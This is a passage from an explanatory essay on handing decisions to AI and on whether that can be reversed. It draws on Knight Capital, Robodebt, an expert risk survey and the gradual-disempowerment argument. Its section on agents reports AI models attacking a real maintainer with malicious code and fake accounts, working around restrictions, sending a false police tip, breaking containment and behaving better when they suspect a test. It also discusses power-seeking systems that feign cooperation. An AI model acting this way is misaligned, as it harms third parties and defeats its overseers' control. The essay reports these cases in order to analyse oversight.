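| Acknowledged loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Acknowledged overreliance or unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Acknowledged discrimination by AI | 41% | 18.5% |
| Acknowledged no AI risk at all | 32% | 62% |

The estimate is 0.4% because none of the 100 companies that the researchers randomly sampled from outside the top 100 acknowledged a loss of human agency. With a sample that small, the true share could be as high as about 3%. All four companies that did acknowledge it were in the information sector (software, telecoms and media). None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies in the top 100 did, although Article 22 and the AI Act have some of their clearest applications in finance.

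A bank that publishes nothing about the risk may still be managing it, or may think it has none because its employees sign every decision. Saeri and colleagues contacted 178 of the companies to correct the record, and only 16 replied. They collected most documents in early 2026, and their sample leaves out unlisted companies such as OpenAI. Discrimination may get more attention because customers already sue over it.

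Compulsory disclosure could change how companies behave. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions, which then fell by about 8% relative to those of European peers. But emissions have a common unit, whereas companies would first need to agree on how to count the decisions they delegate to AI. If they only had to mention the risk, many might publish the same standard paragraph.

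### How to tell whether a rule has worked

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a loan system has a stop button and a trained overseer. The inspector has to plant some bad decisions to learn whether the overseer would use the button. If overseers catch no more of these after a rule takes effect than before, the rule has not improved their checking, even if the paperwork is complete. The rule might still have done some good if companies withdrew their worst systems to avoid inspection, so regulators should count withdrawn systems too.

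Britain's change of law allows a natural comparison between British and Irish lenders, which worked under nearly the same Article 22 until February 2026. Regulators could track how many loans each group decides without a person, how many applicants appeal and how often appeals succeed. The success rate alone would mislead, because a low rate could come from accurate software or from reviewers who always uphold its decisions.

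Wrong refusals are also hard to count, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lenders could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants the software would refuse, with a cap on losses. If British lenders automated far more decisions without wrongly refusing more people, the EU's stricter rule would be hard to defend on accuracy, though some people would still value it as a right. A rise in wrong refusals would suggest that the old rule had protected applicants.

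Rules on weapons are harder to test because armed forces keep the necessary records secret. An independent inspector with security clearance could check the kind of review records that are missing in the Maven dispute. Nobody outside the two governments can check the promise Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in a similar way.

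## What goes wrong when AI acts unattended, and whether it can be reversed

A stop button protects people only if somebody presses it in time. Suppose a fault in a company's payment software costs *r* per hour, and people take *n* hours to notice it and another *s* hours to stop it. The company has then lost

*r*(*n* + *s*)

before anyone starts to repair the damage. A faster machine raises *r*, and an absent supervisor raises *n*. Two failures of older software, neither of which involved AI, show how much damage can build up when a machine is very fast, or when nobody with authority is willing to stop it.

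### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A 2013 order against the company by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces what went wrong.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

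On 1 August, from 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them because the counter was gone. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

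Knight's staff were at their desks the whole time. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but the information on their screen was delayed and did not include the account's limit. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

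A person could easily have prevented the loss before 9:30. The SEC concluded that double-checking the servers could have done so, as could requiring someone to read the emails. After 9:30, anyone with the authority to disconnect the router could have saved roughly $10 million for each minute sooner they did so. An automatic limit would have been far quicker. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

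Knight also had a warning the year before, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Robodebt

Knight was losing its own money and stopped within the hour, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which took money from other people, ran for more than four years.

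Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme, begun in 2015, to recover welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly showed annual income. A program spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. People had to explain any difference. Those who did not reply, or could not find old payslips, could receive a debt based on the average.

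Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The program averages the earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it calculates that the student was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and owes A$5,850, when the student actually owes nothing.

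Officials used to look into such differences themselves and could ask an employer for the payslips. From 2016, recipients had to do this work under the online system, sometimes for jobs they had left five or more years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

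Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so it lost only the cases in front of him and kept using the method in others. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, just before conceding a test case in court. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

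An official who phoned the student's old employer would have found that there was no debt. But an official told to accept the average would have approved the debt, and having a human in the loop would not have made the scheme any fairer. The ministers and senior civil servants who could have stopped Robodebt did not suffer the harm it caused, and the money it brought in counted as a saving.

### Agents on live websites

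Knight's router and the Robodebt program each repeated one mistake. AI agents choose how to do a task, so they can make mistakes nobody anticipated.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber security test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's account, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident" (October 2026), reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month.

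When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A company therefore can't predict what an agent will do by asking it what would be wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from models behaving better when they suspect they are being tested.

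On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

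In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. It took two months for anyone to detect the incident and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* in October. Models from companies other than Anthropic have also been involved in such incidents. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model broke out of its containment in July and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

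The police tip was a much smaller failure than Knight's, but it took far longer to find. A trading loss shows up on somebody's screen within minutes, whereas a false tip looks like any other, causes the sender no loss and sets off no alarm, so someone has to go looking for it. A company that reviews a random 2% of its agents' sessions has a 2% chance of catching something that happened in one of them. The same fault would have to occur in 35 sessions before the company had an even chance of seeing it once. Automated monitors can read every session and will catch more, but only the kinds of behaviour they can recognise.

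These incidents do not show how often agents do such things, because the number of sessions that went well is unknown. They also come from organisations that employ people to look for them. A small firm that runs an agent overnight might have similar incidents and never learn of them.

### How sensible delegations could add up

Everything described so far has already happened, and none of it threatened a whole society. Some researchers expect delegation to cause a catastrophe on that scale, but this is a forecast. It could happen through a series of steps that each look reasonable to the people taking them, without any single dramatic failure.

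It starts with decisions like the one in the accounts office. A company drops its clerk's approval after finding that it costs more than it saves. A bank does the same with small loans, a ministry with routine benefit claims and a hospital with repeat prescriptions. Each may be right to do so. Competition then pushes others to follow. After some years, the people who once made these decisions have retired or are out of practice, although experiments have not yet shown how quickly such skills fade.

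Many of these organisations would also use copies of the same few models. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all five. If all five use the same model and it treats the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. Each bank is as accurate as before, but applying to another bank no longer helps someone who was wrongly refused.

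Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, connect this problem to research on "algorithmic monoculture", which found that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it makes each user more accurate. They also cite controlled studies in which generative AI improved individuals' work but made it more alike. Whether this happens depends, in their view, on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how far each is tailored to its user and how often people act on the advice. They acknowledge that existing studies do not establish that people widely delegate important personal decisions to AI, because most measure what people intend or report rather than what they do.

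Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, which they could do because their staff still knew how to check in passengers without a computer.

In the last step, institutions stop needing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't work without them. A company needs workers who might leave and customers who might buy elsewhere, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Laws and elections also protect people, but they work partly because institutions need people's cooperation. If AI did most of the work, a strike would cost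 an employer little. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive to its citizens, as some oil-rich governments are.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could not count on one institution to correct another. Voters might want to restrain the AI companies, but those companies would fund much of the government and supply much of what voters read. People would keep their votes and formal rights, but these would gradually have less effect on what happened.

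Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a related failure in "What failure looks like" (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, but reported crimes are easier to measure than actual safety, and complaints are easier to measure than how well a company treats its customers. Software that pursues such targets would mostly help at first. As it improved, it would also find ways to improve the figures without improving what people care about, for example by making complaints harder to file. Regulators would respond with new measures, which more capable software would learn to satisfy in the same way. Eventually people would have excellent figures and little influence over where society was heading. Robodebt was a small version of this problem, since the debts it raised looked like savings as long as nobody checked whether people owed them.

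### An AI that seeks power for itself

The second half of Christiano's essay describes a separate danger, that training might accidentally produce systems that try to gain influence. Such systems would do their jobs well, because that would earn them more responsibility, until a crisis such as a war gave them a better option. Many automated systems might then fail or act against people at the same time, and people might no longer be able to manage without them.

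Gradual disempowerment does not require any system like that. Every AI could do exactly what its owner asked, without lying or seeking power, and people could still lose their influence because each owner wanted something slightly different from what everyone needed. The remedies also differ, since learning to detect hidden goals in a model could prevent the takeover in Christiano's second half, but finding no such goals would not reassure Kulveit. Better measures, competition law and rules that keep people in important posts might slow gradual disempowerment, but would do little against a system that was only pretending to cooperate. The July test does not distinguish the two dangers, because fake accounts would be useful both to a system seeking influence and to one only trying to finish its task.

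### Whether people would simply take the decisions back

Critics of these forecasts point out that people can take back work they have delegated to AI when the results disappoint them, and they often do. In 2025 the payments company Klarna started hiring people for customer service again after its chief executive conceded that relying on AI had lowered quality. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts that it had linked to a voice bot. We would expect such reversals if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, poorly controlled AI is bad business.

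Both companies reversed decisions that hurt their own business. Robodebt hurt people who had no power to end it, while the government, which could have ended it, was collecting the money. Withdrawing a system also depends on somebody noticing that its results are poor, and in Christiano's scenario the figures look good. So the objection is convincing where a company is harmed by its own mistakes and can see them, but much less convincing elsewhere.

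Another reply is that capable and honest AI advisers would warn people that they were losing influence. This could help a great deal, particularly if ordinary citizens had advisers as good as those of governments and large companies. But an honest adviser might also have to tell a business owner that giving up AI while competitors kept using it would only bankrupt the business. Besides a warning, owners in that position need an agreement with their competitors or a law.

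People without jobs can also keep political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most influential voters in many democracies. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably in part because it already had strong institutions. But these societies still depend on human work, and no country has yet tried to run with hardly any human workers, soldiers or officials. The evidence for the last step of the argument is therefore all by analogy, whereas delegation and shared faults already exist.

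### What 272 experts expected

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to compare 24 dangers (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were. Even with practical, affordable precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of doing so.

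"Loss of human agency", which includes handing key decisions to AI, is the risk closest to gradual disempowerment. It was not among the five risks with the highest average severity scores (3.44 to 3.49 out of 5), or among the five that experts most often chose as one of their three biggest worries. The minimum of 5% applies to it as it does to the other risks. One panellist, who did not expect cheap precautions to stop "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in", put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without those precautions and 5% with them. Another expected society to come to depend on millions of interacting agents, and doubted that anyone could then "just turn it off".

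Over-reliance ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest this may be because people worry more about vivid risks outside their own field, or because they care about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture.

The design of the study supports both explanations. All the experts could name over-reliance as a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it, at most 111 people, rated its severity. The severity scale has categories for harms such as deaths and damage to money, infrastructure or privacy, but none for a slow loss of skill or judgement. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts had to rate a risk by its most serious kind of harm. This favours a risk that might produce one disaster over one that does moderate harm in many ways.

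Averages have a similar effect. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm (level 3) scores 3.0, while a risk with a 60% chance of minor harm (level 2) and a 40% chance of catastrophe (level 5) scores 3.2 and ranks higher. An expert could reasonably worry more about the certain one. Five years is also a short time for skills to fade and institutions to change. One panellist wrote that over-reliance "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it.

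The category also includes emotional dependence on chatbots and scams that exploit people's trust in AI, so some of the experts who chose it may have been thinking of those harms rather than delegated decisions. A difference of twelve places may also reflect a small difference in score, since the top five were only 0.05 points apart.

The probabilities deserve some caution. Knight's loss and the Robodebt claims would both count as "severe" on this scale, one level below catastrophic, and Knight's loss would have to be more than 200 times larger to reach $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments have put the chances at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters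 do. The experts also answered before the incidents of 2026.

### What it takes to take a decision back

To reverse a delegation to a machine, people have to stop the machine, correct the decisions it has already made, and do its job afterwards. The table compares four cases, including the algorithm that set school grades in England in 2020.

| Case | When it stopped | Correcting past decisions | Doing the job without it |
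|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | After 45 minutes | Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks | Seven servers had worked correctly |
| Ofqual's grades | Four days after results for 18-year-olds | Students could have their teachers' grades instead | Schools had already submitted those grades |
| Robodebt | After more than four years | Refunds from 2020, but no remedy for the deaths | Officials could ask for payslips again |
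| False police tip | It was a single act | The tip had gone to spam | Not needed |

The grading algorithm and Robodebt both harmed many people, but the government withdrew the algorithm within days. Students all received their grades on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and protested together. Robodebt's letters arrived one at a time, and each recipient had to work out alone whether the debt was real. Schools had also kept the teachers' judgements for every student, so the government could use those instead of the algorithm's grades.

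Taking a decision back requires people who have the skill and the authority to make it, records of what the machine did and why, and enough time. An accounts office can estimate whether it has enough. Let *V* be the number of invoices that arrive each day, *K* the number its staff can handle without the software, and *B* the largest backlog the company can survive. If the software goes off, the company has

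*B* / (*V* − *K*)

days to find and train more people.

Suppose 150 invoices arrive each working day, the one remaining clerk can process 50 by hand, and suppliers will tolerate a backlog of 2,000. The company has 20 working days to train two more clerks, which is feasible if former staff are still around. If the business then grows tenfold, to 1,500 invoices a day, it may still have only one clerk, because the software handled the growth. Even if it can survive a backlog ten times as large, it has less than 14 working days to find 29 more clerks. The delegation became irreversible as the volume grew, without anyone deciding that it should.

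A company in that position would probably switch to another AI supplier. Switching protects against one bad product, and against a shared fault if the new model was developed separately, but it does not return the decision to people.

Records of people deciding without AI can also run out, and without them nobody can tell whether software decides worse than people do. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that people who consult AI change their own behaviour, so later "human" data reflects the models' influence. A hospital that wants a fair comparison in 2035 may have to save some records of its doctors' unaided decisions now.

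Companies could hold drills to test whether their staff can still take decisions back from AI. An accounts office could switch off its payment software without warning for two days each year, and record how many invoices its staff process and how long they take to get back to normal. If the results get worse each year, the company is losing its ability to take those decisions back. Regulators could require such drills from banks and hospitals, and study how these institutions cope when a large AI supplier has an outage.

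Drills can't test the larger forecast, because a society might be able to do without its machines and still never choose to. A public register of delegations that went wrong would provide better evidence, if it recorded who bore the harm, who had the power to stop the system and how long stopping it took. If governments and courts regularly took only months to shut down systems that were profitable for their operators but bad for everyone else, Kulveit's forecast would look much less likely. If nearly all the reversals were like Klarna's, where the operator was losing out, the register would show only that people can take back decisions companies no longer want to delegate.
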